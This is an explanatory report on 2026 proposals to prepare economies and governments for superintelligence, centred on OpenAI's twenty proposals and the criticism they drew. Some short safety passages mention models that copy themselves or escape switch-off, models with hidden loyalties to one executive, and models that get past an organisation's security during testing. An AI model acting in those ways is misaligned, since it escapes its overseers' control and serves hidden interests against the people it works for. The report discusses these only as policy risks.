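# Industrial policy for transformative AI: proposals to prepare economies and public institutions for superintelligence

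## What are governments being asked to prepare for?

Industrial policy for transformative AI is a loose set of proposals for changing taxes, ownership, welfare, work and safety regulation before AI systems can do most of the work people are now paid to do. AI companies, economists and legislators have all contributed. The best-known text is OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), released on 6 April as a starting point for discussion. Its subject is "superintelligence", a kind of software that "does not currently exist", as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) noted that day. The proposals therefore depend heavily on predictions of what the technology will be able to do.

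### Superintelligence, AGI and transformative AI

Writers on this subject move freely between three terms that measure different things.

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, the economists Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) describe artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. One example would be a single system that could keep a firm's books, translate its contracts and plan its delivery routes, each about as well as a competent employee. Some of the researchers they cite think present-day models already meet this definition.

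OpenAI defines superintelligence by its level of ability, as AI "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI" (quoted in Patheos' *OpenAI's Proposed "Industrial Policy"*). The comparison with AI-assisted humans makes this a demanding standard. A good chemist with a good AI model is already more capable than the chemist alone, and a superintelligent system would have to design better drugs than the two together. Journalists often use the word more loosely, for software that beats people at all kinds of tasks.

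The term "transformative AI" describes AI by its economic effect. The philanthropy executive Holden Karnofsky defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Growiec and colleagues also use a stricter definition, under which AI lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people, without help. Neither definition requires any single system to be a genius. Hundreds of millions of copies of cheap software no cleverer than an ordinary office worker could transform an economy, while a program that proved theorems beyond any living mathematician might leave wages roughly unchanged if it were very expensive to run.

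The distinction matters for policy because taxes and welfare have to follow AI's effects on the economy, while safety rules have to follow what the systems can do. A country could plausibly need either set of reforms well before the other.

### What economists mean by industrial policy

*The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024), a survey of the field, defines industrial policies as those that explicitly aim to transform the structure of economic activity for some public goal. The essential feature is choice, since a government that promotes semiconductors is declining, usually without saying so, to promote something else. Subsidies are the most familiar instrument, but the survey also counts import protection, exemptions from particular regulations, publicly provided land or training, and regular round tables between officials and firms. A government can also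 invest public money directly or buy the product (procurement), which gives a young industry its first dependable customer. Help normally comes with conditions. For example, a firm may receive a payment only once it has hired a target number of workers.

The case for industrial policy rests mostly on market failures. One is the externality, a benefit that reaches people who do not pay for it. When a firm works out how to make a better battery, its rivals learn from it but the firm cannot charge them, so it spends less on learning than would be best for society. Similarly, a manufacturer that buys the cheapest foreign rare earths has no reason to consider the risk to the whole country's security of supply. A subsidy aimed at these wider benefits corrects the incentive.

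Coordination failures are often cheaper to fix. Suppose a data centre and a power line are each profitable only if the other is built. Each investor waits for the other, so neither builds. Juhász and colleagues point out that the remedy need not involve a subsidy. Officials can get both investors to commit at once, or offer a guarantee that costs nothing if the plan works.

Finally, they argue that the public spending governments would do anyway always favours somebody. A new port helps whoever is near it, and a training budget for welders does little for nurses. A government that deliberately chooses whom to favour is therefore already doing industrial policy.

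Economists object to industrial policy mainly on practical grounds. Sceptics doubt that officials can identify market failures, and they expect lobbyists to steer the money towards private gain. Juhász and colleagues reply that a government does not need to pick winners every time, as long as it can stop supporting the losers. The US Department of Energy's loan guarantee to the solar manufacturer Solyndra failed, but a similar guarantee helped Tesla survive a crisis. They also report that recent, more careful studies have produced more favourable results than older ones, and tend to find that industrial policy shifted resources in the intended direction. They acknowledge that this does not show the policy addressed the right problem, since a programme can raise investment in steel as planned when the market failure was in pharmaceuticals.

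### OpenAI's wider use, and the New Deal comparison

OpenAI has adopted the term "industrial policy" and broadened its meaning. Its newsletter *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* justifies such policy in cases where "market forces alone aren't sufficient" because existing institutions cannot manage the opportunities and risks of a new technology. That justification is broader than market failure in the economist's sense, since institutions can be inadequate for many reasons.

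The tools OpenAI proposes are fairly conventional. *Welcome to the Machine*, a free-market critique from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, quotes its list: research funding, workforce development, "market-shaping tools" and targeted regulation. In the next lines, which Patheos prints, OpenAI wants governments to expand whatever works through procurement, regulation and investment. Several of the ideas, including a faster build-out of the electricity grid and a deliberate expansion of jobs in care and education, would also pass Juhász and colleagues' test.

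Many of the other proposals would not count as industrial policy. A tax system that relies less on wages does not favour one industry over another, and neither do benefits that follow a worker from job to job. Legal limits on how governments use AI are even further from industrial policy. These proposals belong to tax law, social insurance and safety regulation. The distinction matters because the evidence on industrial policy comes from cases like shipbuilding, textiles and the space race. That evidence is relevant to the grid proposal, but it is almost no help in judging whether portable benefits work. Each proposal outside industrial policy needs its own evidence.

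"New social contract", a term OpenAI also uses, is a better label for the proposals as a whole because they would revise what citizens, employers and the state owe one another. In a passage quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the company credits the Progressive Era of the early 1900s and the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's programme of the 1930s, with adapting society to electricity, the combustion engine and mass production through labour protections, safety standards, social safety nets and wider access to education. It says superintelligence will require something even more ambitious. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same comparison to Allen and VandeHei in *Sam's superintelligence New Deal*, a column for the news site Axios.

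The New Deal comparison explains why the proposals range so widely, since the New Deal was also a collection of measures without a single economic theory behind them. The comparison fits less well on timing, because Roosevelt legislated during a depression, for people who had already lost their jobs, whereas OpenAI is asking governments to act before the disruption. The text is also far from a legislative programme. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported that some readers saw little resemblance to Roosevelt-era law-making, and OpenAI calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

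### What AI systems can do in late 2026

Whether early preparation makes sense depends partly on how quickly AI is improving. The most cited measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its researchers time people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to AI models. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model could replace a person for two hours of an ordinary working day.

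The horizon has grown exponentially. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. Growiec and colleagues, using a METR figure from 2025, give seven months. Over a year, a four-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by eight, while a seven-month doubling time multiplies it by a little more than three.

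Doublings of an AI model's time horizon do not always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take a person about two minutes and tasks that take thirty. A model that went from three-minute tasks to thirty-minute tasks had therefore advanced much less than one that went from thirty minutes to five hours, though both multiplied their horizon by ten. The usual assumption held up fairly well outside that range, so the correction lowers estimates of early progress more than estimates of recent progress.

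The more serious doubt is whether this progress extends to all kinds of task. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training reinforces the successful ones. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics. In November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did badly at work that called for judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

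Records of real work suggest the same thing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared benchmark trends with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their own companies. He found that the length of research task AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly inside OpenAI from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The OpenAI data cover only four months and come from the company itself, but they describe actual work.

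A second trend is the use of AI in AI research, which could make the technology advance faster than any legislature can respond. From August to October 2026 METR examined internal records at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this share was uncertain. People still ran the research, mostly using AI as an assistant. In informal polls, staff guessed that the latest model made them up to twelve times faster. METR treated these guesses as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

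Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the published report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. The measure also favours tasks that are easy to verify, and the baseline period may have been unusually slow. Both would exaggerate the speed-up.

The measurements are strong evidence that AI is getting better very quickly at work that can be marked automatically. They provide much less evidence about work that depends on taste, judgement or choosing what to do next, which makes up a large part of most jobs. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) called the abilities of AI systems "jagged" in the *International AI Safety Report* and thought it plausible that progress to 2030 could slow, continue or accelerate dramatically.

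### Labour share, economic rent and wealth

One of the ideas behind the economic proposals is the labour share, the part of income that pays for work. If a village of ten households earns $1 million a year, with $600,000 going to wages and $400,000 to whoever owns the land, machines and firms, its labour share is 60 per cent. If AI then doubles the village's income to $2 million but total wages rise only to $700,000, the labour share falls to 35 per cent, even though the average worker earns more. People who argue about AI and inequality often misunderstand each other on this point.

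The owners now receive $1.3 million. Suppose $900,000 would have been enough to persuade them to keep the machines running and replace them as they wear out. The remaining $400,000 is economic rent, income above what it takes to keep a resource or business in its present use. It might exist because one firm controls an AI model that nobody else can match. Tax designers are drawn to rent because, in principle, a government can take part of it without driving anyone out of business. But nobody can observe the $900,000 directly, and some of what looks like rent may be the return on a risky earlier investment.

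Finally, suppose one household owns all the machines and could sell them for $15 million. That sum is its wealth, which is measured at a moment in time, while the $1.3 million is income, which is measured over a year. The nine other households have income but almost no wealth, so they gain nothing when the machines become more valuable.

Real economies are also unequal, though less so than the village. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies. They observe that each person has only one brain to hire out, whereas capital can accumulate without limit and pass to heirs.

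Their model shows why AI could shift income from labour, which is spread more evenly, to capital, which is more concentrated. Production needs physical capital, including computers and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. As long as AI is a tool that people use, human work stays essential and keeps a stable share of income. If AI can do every essential task alone, computers and robots become the scarce input, and their owners' share of income climbs towards 100 per cent. This is an extreme case, and the model deliberately leaves out most detail about markets and preferences.

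Governments that take the possibility of superintelligence seriously have four things to prepare. Public revenue comes first in most of the proposals, since a state that taxes mainly wages loses money as the labour share falls. The same fall would reduce household income, so people who live on wages would need another source, whether benefits or a stake in the capital. Working life covers hours, benefits and how much say employees have over the AI that their employers bring in. Safety oversight covers the testing and control of the AI systems themselves, and would be necessary even if the labour share didn't change.

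## What have OpenAI and other AI companies proposed?

OpenAI's paper of 6 April 2026 contains 20 proposals that together cover all four of these areas. OpenAI says its policy and research teams developed them jointly. It also says the changes governments are now discussing, mostly updates to existing policies, fall well short of what AI will require. The proposals focus on the United States, though OpenAI adds that the solutions must eventually be global. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, OpenAI warns that the economic gains could concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI".

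### Three principles

OpenAI starts from three principles, which Gardels reprints at length. The first is to share prosperity broadly, so that people see material improvements such as lower costs, better health and education, and more security. OpenAI says "we will have failed" if a few people end up controlling AI and taking the benefits.

The second principle is to mitigate risks. The risks OpenAI lists are economic disruption, the misuse of AI in hacking and biology, and loss of control over AI systems. It asks for regulation, but warns against regulatory capture, where established companies shape the rules so that newcomers cannot compete.

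The third principle, to democratise access and agency, could easily conflict with the second, because giving everybody a dangerous system spreads the danger. OpenAI's answer is two levels of access. Some of the most powerful models may need controls, while everyone should be able to use AI that is affordable, protects their privacy and gives them real influence at work, in markets and in politics. A small accountancy firm could then compete using a good general model, even if only vetted laboratories could use the strongest model for biology. But if the restricted models are also the ones that earn most of the money, access to the weaker models will do little to spread the gains.

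### Eleven proposals for an open economy

OpenAI begins by proposing that employees have a formal role in deciding how their employer uses AI, because they know best how their work gets done. According to The Decoder, the company suggests using AI first for dangerous, repetitive or physically demanding tasks, and says AI should not add to workloads, limit autonomy or undercut fair pay. OpenAI's phrase "formal input" could mean that workers can veto a new AI scheduling system, for example, or only that managers must consult them and are free to ignore their views.

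OpenAI also suggests helping people start AI-based businesses with "startup-in-a-box" packages of small grants, model contracts and shared infrastructure. Worker organisations would arrange training and help negotiate contracts. A bookkeeper who had lost her job could use a package to set up her own practice without first paying a lawyer or building a back office.

The "Right to AI" would treat basic access to AI much like literacy or electricity, with free or low-cost options and enough training to use them. OpenAI also argues for this right in Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right*, but says it does not include "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems".

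OpenAI's tax proposal aims to keep programmes such as Social Security, the American public pension, funded if workers' share of national income falls. OpenAI says policymakers could rely more on taxing capital, for example by raising taxes on the richest people's investment gains or on company profits, or by adopting "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). It also raises the possibility of taxes related to automated labour.

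OpenAI presents these as options and gives no rates. A government could follow the advice by raising corporation tax by one percentage point and doing nothing else, or by doubling the tax on rich people's investment gains. The phrase "AI-driven returns" is also ambiguous. It could cover only companies that sell AI, or also a bank that made more money after using AI to cut its costs.

Alongside the taxes, OpenAI proposes incentives for companies to "retain, retrain, and invest in workers" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). These would be modelled on research and development tax credits, which let a company subtract part of its research spending from its tax bill. A company could receive a similar benefit for retraining workers instead of dismissing them.

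The Public Wealth Fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no shares. It could make long-term investments in AI companies and other businesses that adopt AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI does not say where the money would come from, leaving policymakers and AI companies to decide that together. Companies that might have to pay into the fund would therefore help decide how it is financed. Gardels points out that Altman has elsewhere suggested an annual levy that large companies would pay in shares.

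OpenAI proposes expanding the electricity grid as an immediate step, using partnerships between government and private companies to address funding gaps, slow permits and the difficulty of siting high-voltage lines. SiliconANGLE adds that governments could offer utilities financial incentives and make it easier to obtain components such as advanced conductors, which carry more power than ordinary cables. The partnerships should protect taxpayers from commercial losses and lower household energy costs, while AI data centres "pay their own way". OpenAI would benefit more directly from this proposal than from most of the others, since it needs a lot of electricity to train and run its models.

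Under OpenAI's proposal for "efficiency dividends", companies whose operating costs fall because of AI would put more into pensions, healthcare and childcare. NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains* quotes the most detailed part of the proposal, a time-limited trial of a 32-hour week run by employers and unions, with no loss of pay and no fall in output or service. If the trial succeeds, staff would keep the freed hours as a permanently shorter week, as paid leave they can save up, or as a mixture. Maintaining output would be demanding, because a team that now works 40 hours would have to produce 25 per cent more per hour. OpenAI also suggests "benefits bonuses" tied to productivity.

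To support people who lose their jobs, OpenAI proposes first repairing unemployment insurance, food assistance and Social Security so they can cope with large numbers of claims. Governments would then define extra help in advance, such as fast cash payments, training vouchers and wage insurance. This help would start automatically when AI-related disruption passed a set level and stop once conditions stabilised. OpenAI does not specify the level. An ordinary recession might trigger the extra help if the threshold were 6 per cent unemployment, while a 10 per cent threshold could leave many people waiting.

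Many Americans depend on an employer for health insurance and a pension. OpenAI proposes portable benefits, so that healthcare, retirement savings and training would follow workers from job to job. This would help people whose jobs AI had eliminated and people who wanted to leave a safe job to start a business.

OpenAI expects demand for human contact to last, so it wants to expand jobs in childcare, elder care, education, healthcare and community services. AI could take over some of the paperwork. A "family benefit" would support family caregivers, who could combine it with part-time work, study or starting a business.

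OpenAI's last economic proposal is a network of laboratories that use AI to speed up experiments. An AI model might generate a thousand ideas for new battery materials in an afternoon, but somebody still has to make and test them. OpenAI wants to spread this testing capacity across universities, community colleges, hospitals and regional research centres, so that elite institutions don't get all of it.

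OpenAI gives no timetable for any of these economic changes, and no tax rates, fund size or trigger levels, so nobody can work out what the package would cost or how much a particular household would gain.

### Nine proposals for a resilient society

The second half of the paper deals with safety and accountability. OpenAI first wants better defences against misuse, particularly in cybersecurity and biology. AI would do some of the work by modelling threats and red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. Other tools would help identify and produce medical treatments quickly during an outbreak.

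Governments could encourage this work through what OpenAI calls "competitive safety markets", using public purchasing, technical standards and insurance. For example, an insurer might charge less to a hospital that installed a well-tested defence against AI-assisted hacking. Security companies would then have a reason to build better defences.

An "AI trust stack" would let people check where AI-generated content came from, or which system took an action. If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks for someone) ordered $50,000 of timber, the supplier could confirm that a real customer had authorised it. OpenAI says the stack should protect privacy and avoid blanket surveillance.

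OpenAI also wants common standards for auditing AI, and more auditors. It would reserve the strictest audits, before and after release, for a few models that could materially increase chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says these rules should apply "only to a small number of companies and the most advanced ...", which would spare smaller developers the cost. But it is hard to decide which models to include, because a smaller company may later build a cheaper model with the same dangerous capabilities.

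Containment playbooks are plans for cases where a developer can no longer simply switch a model off. Someone might have published its weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, letting anyone with suitable computers run it, or the system might be copying itself. OpenAI wants governments and companies to agree on the response beforehand, as health authorities do for epidemics.

To catch problems earlier, OpenAI proposes that companies report AI failures, misuse and near misses to a designated authority. Reports would include cases where a model's internal reasoning looked worrying even though it had done no harm. OpenAI wants the system to help people learn and prevent accidents, without punishing those who report. Companies would then have less reason to hide near misses, but careless ones would also have less to fear.

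Two of the proposals concern the use of power. One is that frontier developers should adopt structures that commit them to the public interest, such as the public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI adds that these companies should commit to substantial charitable giving. The other is that developers should guard against their own insiders by protecting model weights and checking models for "hidden loyalties". A model with a hidden loyalty might work normally for every customer while secretly favouring one executive.

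OpenAI proposes clear limits on how governments use AI and high standards for its reliability. It argues that AI could also make officials more accountable, since AI-assisted work leaves digital records that oversight bodies can search. It wants to update the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets the public request government documents, and to settle when an official's conversation with an AI model counts as a federal record.

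The remaining proposals cover public participation and international cooperation. Developers would publish specifications of how their models should behave, and governments would find representative ways for citizens to influence those specifications. An international network of AI institutes would share information about risks, coordinate tests and respond to crises.

### How OpenAI's emphasis changed after 2025

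OpenAI's earlier policy papers emphasized growth and infrastructure more than this one. Its Economic Blueprint, *AI in America* (2025), came out on 13 January and promised that software developers and companies of all sizes would thrive if the country handled AI well. On 20 February, OpenAI (2025) added proposals for training workers at the federal, state and local levels.

*Star-Spangled AI*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, interprets the January paper as a political turn by OpenAI. It notes that two years earlier the company had stressed the risks of advanced models and the importance of government oversight, and argues that after the 2024 election it was rejecting oversight in language borrowed from the political right. The group favours safeguards, so it had a reason to be critical, but it also found some good ideas in the paper.

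OpenAI's submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 27 October 2025 dealt mainly with energy. OpenAI (2025) asked the United States to add 100 gigawatts of energy capacity a year. A large nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt. The annual request was ten times the total capacity committed to Stargate, OpenAI's own $500 billion, 10-gigawatt data-centre programme. The company had already announced six sites with nearly seven gigawatts of planned capacity, at a cost of more than $400 billion over three years.

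The submission contained four requests to the federal government: to invest in manufacturing, remove or modernise regulations that hold back energy, help pay for training and AI education, and keep advanced AI serving national security. None concerned taxes on capital, public ownership or income support.

In a separate paper on the workforce that month, OpenAI (2025) was fairly reassuring about jobs, arguing that work depends on collaboration, judgement and relationships, which current models do not replicate, and that earlier technologies had created new jobs as they automated old tasks. Less than six months later, OpenAI proposed emergency support for workers on a national scale. The two positions are compatible, because the first was about current models and the second about superintelligence. But the October papers gave little indication that OpenAI would propose a public wealth fund.

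The older ideas did survive. Energy became one proposal among 20, and training appears in several of the others.

### What has OpenAI done since April?

OpenAI invited comments by email and offered research grants of up to $100,000, along with up to $1 million in API credits, which pay for use of its models. It also said it would open a workshop in Washington, DC, in May to host discussions of the ideas. By 9 June OpenAI had received more than 400 responses, closed the inbox and begun reviewing possible grant recipients.

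On 17 August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants for 14 projects led by independent organisations. OpenAI said the projects would test, challenge and build on its proposals. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, reported that they would share $1 million in funding, an average of about $71,000 each, plus up to $1 million in additional support. Recipients include the Tax Foundation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Progressive Policy Institute and the American Enterprise Institute. Other recipients are based in Europe, Brazil, Singapore and South Korea.

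The range of recipients is encouraging, since the American Enterprise Institute and the Progressive Policy Institute hold quite different views on taxation and welfare. But the grants are small. An average grant might pay for part of one researcher's year, which is enough for a report or a dataset but not for a serious trial of a four-day week. OpenAI said in its call for applications, *Industrial Policy Grants*, that it generally expected projects to finish within six to twelve months. On that schedule, most results will arrive between February and August 2027.

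OpenAI has become more specific about safety than about the economy. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) supported three state safety measures, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It also asked Congress to require tests of the most capable models by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In return, it wants a comprehensive federal framework to override state laws on the same frontier risks. Companies would then face one set of rules, but states could no longer set stricter ones if they thought the federal rules too weak.

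The economic commitments in that agenda are vaguer. OpenAI says it will work with policymakers on a programme that "contemplates" portable benefits, changes to taxation, public wealth funds and adaptive safety nets, but it names no bill that would create any of them. It is more specific about electricity, where it supports special tariffs that make data centres pay the additional costs they create.

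OpenAI also asks for "industry-neutral" taxes and incentives for data centres. This may be in tension with its April suggestion of targeted measures on AI-driven returns, which would single out income from one technology. The two requests do not strictly contradict, since a state could treat data centres like any other building while the federal government taxed AI profits. OpenAI would still have to explain which taxes and incentives should be neutral and which should not.

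By September OpenAI had gone further on safety. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), its chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national requirements for the few laboratories building the most capable systems. He also endorsed four more California bills, covering independent safety assessors, the regulation of AI auditors, companion chatbots used by children, and screening by companies that make synthetic DNA. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills, but Lehane said the recent jump in AI capabilities had changed its view.

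OpenAI's proposal for incident reporting has become more definite since April, when it suggested apparently confidential reports to an authority to help people learn from incidents. Lehane now says companies should also have to promptly notify an organisation in writing if, during development or testing, their model gets past that organisation's security without permission and accesses, alters or destroys protected material.

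OpenAI has not firmed up its proposals on taxes or ownership in the same way. A week before Lehane's article, OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* (2026) advised ministers of the G20, a group of large economies. The paper concentrates on affordable AI, training and help for new businesses, and describes the April proposals as exploratory options that people may "refine, challenge, combine, or reject".

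The G20 paper adds a reason to think that access alone will not be enough. OpenAI describes a "conversion gap" between people who merely have AI and those who can turn it into useful work and income. In its data for June 2026, the tenth of firms that used AI most heavily generated 8.3 times as much AI output per active user as firms in the middle, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI attributes the gap partly to training, tools and the redesign of work. The measure counts tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces, and OpenAI notes that tokens are not an economic outcome. A firm could produce eight times as much text without earning more, so although the figures are good evidence that AI use is diverging, they are weak evidence that income is diverging too.

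### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic published economic proposals of this kind before OpenAI did. It released a list of possible policy responses in October 2025, the same month OpenAI was asking the White House for more energy.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree most clearly about safety. In June 2026 OpenAI published a proposed federal framework for frontier AI. Eight days later Anthropic published its own, along with the essay "Policy on the AI Exponential" by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, compares what the two proposals would allow after the government tests a model. OpenAI's would not let the evaluator block the model's release, while Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse deployment if the model failed, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft.

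OpenAI and Anthropic both support testing AI models, but they propose very different powers to act on the results. If a test found that a new model gave dangerous help with making a virus, the evaluator OpenAI proposes could report the danger but would need another authority to stop the release. The regulator Anthropic proposes could stop it directly, though a mistaken or politically motivated regulator could also hold back a safe and useful model.

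Google's older texts put more weight on helping people adopt AI. *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (Ben-Ishai et al., 2024), written in January 2024 by six people at Google, including its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, draws on the history of technology to discuss whether AI will bring growth and who will benefit. It argues that AI could help businesses innovate and become more productive. Google's *An opportunity agenda for AI* proposes practical steps, including national training programmes, AI in public services and help for small businesses. Google also wants governments to train their own technical staff and recruit from the private sector. These ideas overlap with OpenAI's proposals on access and skills, but they predate the 2026 debate and may not reflect everything Google now supports.

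The table sets out the main positions and the conditions attached to them.

| Instrument | Company | Conditions or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Higher taxes on capital gains, corporate income or AI returns | OpenAI | Presented as options, with no rates |
| Public wealth fund | OpenAI | Policymakers and AI companies would decide together how to fund it |
| Automatic support for displaced workers | OpenAI | Starts when disruption passes a threshold, which OpenAI does not set |
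| 32-hour week | OpenAI | Limited trials first, with full pay and no loss of output or service |
| Data centres pay for their power | OpenAI | State regulators would set tariffs covering the additional costs |
| Wider access to AI | OpenAI | Does not include unmediated access to the most advanced systems |
| AI training and adoption | Google | Governments would work with companies and civil society |
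| Mandatory federal testing of frontier models | OpenAI | Only for the most capable models; federal law would override state laws on the same risks |
| Federal testing with power to stop a release | Anthropic | Applies when a model fails, according to the Institute for Security and Technology |

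## How was OpenAI's paper received, and does the company's record bear out the criticism?

Several early commentators on OpenAI's April paper agreed that governments were unprepared for AI but were less sure that OpenAI should be the one to say so. On the day the paper came out, The New Yorker published an eighteen-month investigation that raised doubts about Sam Altman's trustworthiness, including on safety.

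### An interested author

Lucia Velasco, a senior economist at the Inter-American Development Bank who used to lead AI policy at a United Nations office, told Fortune that OpenAI was "the most interested party" in the outcome of the debate. She said its proposals would leave it a lot of freedom, within limits it had largely helped to define. She did not think this was a reason to dismiss the paper. She said most governments still treat AI as a technology problem, when it is a structural change in the economy. She wanted others to finish the conversation OpenAI had started.

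Gardels, the editor of Noema, was warmer. He too expected a technology company to serve its own interests, but he found the paper more visionary and comprehensive than anything policymakers had produced, and he blamed politicians for leaving the job to the industry. His praise is only comparative, since even a fairly thin plan could be better than what Congress has produced.

If self-interest did shape the paper, it should show in what OpenAI left out. *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*, an essay by a university librarian, credits OpenAI with translating superintelligence into payroll taxes, unemployment insurance and transmission lines, which a city council could discuss. But the librarian found almost nothing on antitrust, or on the concentration of chips, cloud computing and data in a few companies. OpenAI considered how to share the gains after a few firms had captured them,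 but hardly considered how to stop those firms from becoming so dominant. The omission is telling because OpenAI warns that the gains could concentrate in companies like itself. If three companies controlled every strong model, they could still set prices and decide who gets access, even if a public wealth fund sent each household a cheque.

### Old ideas and missing mechanisms

Soribel Feliz, who advised the US Senate on AI in 2023 and 2024, told Fortune that she had heard most of the paper's ideas at the Senate's nine AI policy forums and still had them in her handwritten notes. She did not think the ideas were wrong, but she thought the paper lacked any way of carrying them out.

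*No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, an essay by a self-described supporter of AI, goes further and claims that every proposal corresponds to a bill that has already failed. This is an exaggeration, since the essay concedes that the robot tax has never had a bill number. In any case, a defeated bill may still have been a good one. The more useful point is that OpenAI did not address why these bills failed. It did not name a congressional committee that might take up a proposal or discuss the budget deficit. OpenAI also did not commit itself to anything expensive, though the essay notes that it could have put money into the wealth fund or restored the caps on investors' profits that it removed in 2025.

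Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, made the harshest version of this criticism. He argued that the proposals would require fundamental changes to society, which nobody should expect without a serious political campaign. He therefore read the paper as "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Kevin Callinan of the Irish trade union Fórsa explained how such cover could work in *Big Tech is writing a New Deal, so where is our government?* In his view, a public wealth fund is much harder to pass than sensible safety standards, so a government that concentrates on the fund may spend years on it while AI companies remain unconstrained.

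Leicht's reading is plausible, but the paper also contains nine proposals on safety and accountability, some of which a legislature could pass fairly quickly. Whether the reading is right therefore depends on what OpenAI did when actual safety bills came up.

Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, called the paper "marketing copy dressed as policy proposals". His best example is the proposal to help people start AI-based businesses, which he found would create more customers for AI but had no stated role for state or federal government. He also pointed out that OpenAI could introduce one of its proposals, structured public input into how models behave, now and without a new law. The marketing charge fits some proposals much better than others. For example, a functioning unemployment insurance system would not help OpenAI sell ChatGPT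 subscriptions.

### Too little power for workers, or too much for the state

Callinan thought many of the proposals deserved serious engagement. His main complaint was that workers appear in them as recipients. The word "union" occurs once in the paper's 13 pages, in the passage on trials of a shorter week, and collective bargaining is barely mentioned. He noted that organised labour had forced much of the original New Deal on reluctant employers. Nemitz (2026), a former European Commission director, makes the same historical argument in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*. He stresses that the New Deal ended in binding obligations, whereas OpenAI mostly suggests incentives and cooperation.

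The gap matters because "formal input" might mean only consultation, whereas a union could make a new AI system part of a contract negotiation. Data might also give workers a newer source of leverage, because employers need their judgements to tell whether an AI system is doing the job properly. OpenAI's ideas on worker participation and auditing could strengthen that leverage, but only if workers have some control over the data they produce.

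Unions may not want what OpenAI is offering instead. Liz Shuler, president of the American union federation AFL-CIO, told Semafor that she was sceptical of a separate proposal for AI companies to give equity to the government and share the returns among Americans. She said it had not been the federation's vision of an economy that works for working people.

Free-market critics had the opposite worry. Nicastro (2026), in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, praised portable benefits, simpler ways to start a business and expanding energy infrastructure. But he thought higher taxes on capital would discourage investment, and he did not trust the government to run a wealth fund because state and local pension plans have built up $1.48 trillion in debt. He accepted that superintelligence would probably require changes to the safety net, but objected to enlarging existing programmes.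 The Competitive Enterprise Institute's critique was more sweeping, and its subtitle described schemes to control AI as "progressive tools to control society".

These disagreements are about how much power unions, companies and the state should have, so evidence about OpenAI's sincerity would not settle them. Someone who distrusts public investment would object to the wealth fund no matter who proposed it.

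Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy non-profit Encode, called the paper a real improvement on OpenAI's vaguer earlier documents. He liked its suggestions on auditing, incident reporting and government restrictions on certain uses of AI. He hoped it also meant that people around OpenAI would stop attacking politicians who promoted the same policies, and the company's history can help show whether that is likely.

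### SB 1047 and SB 53

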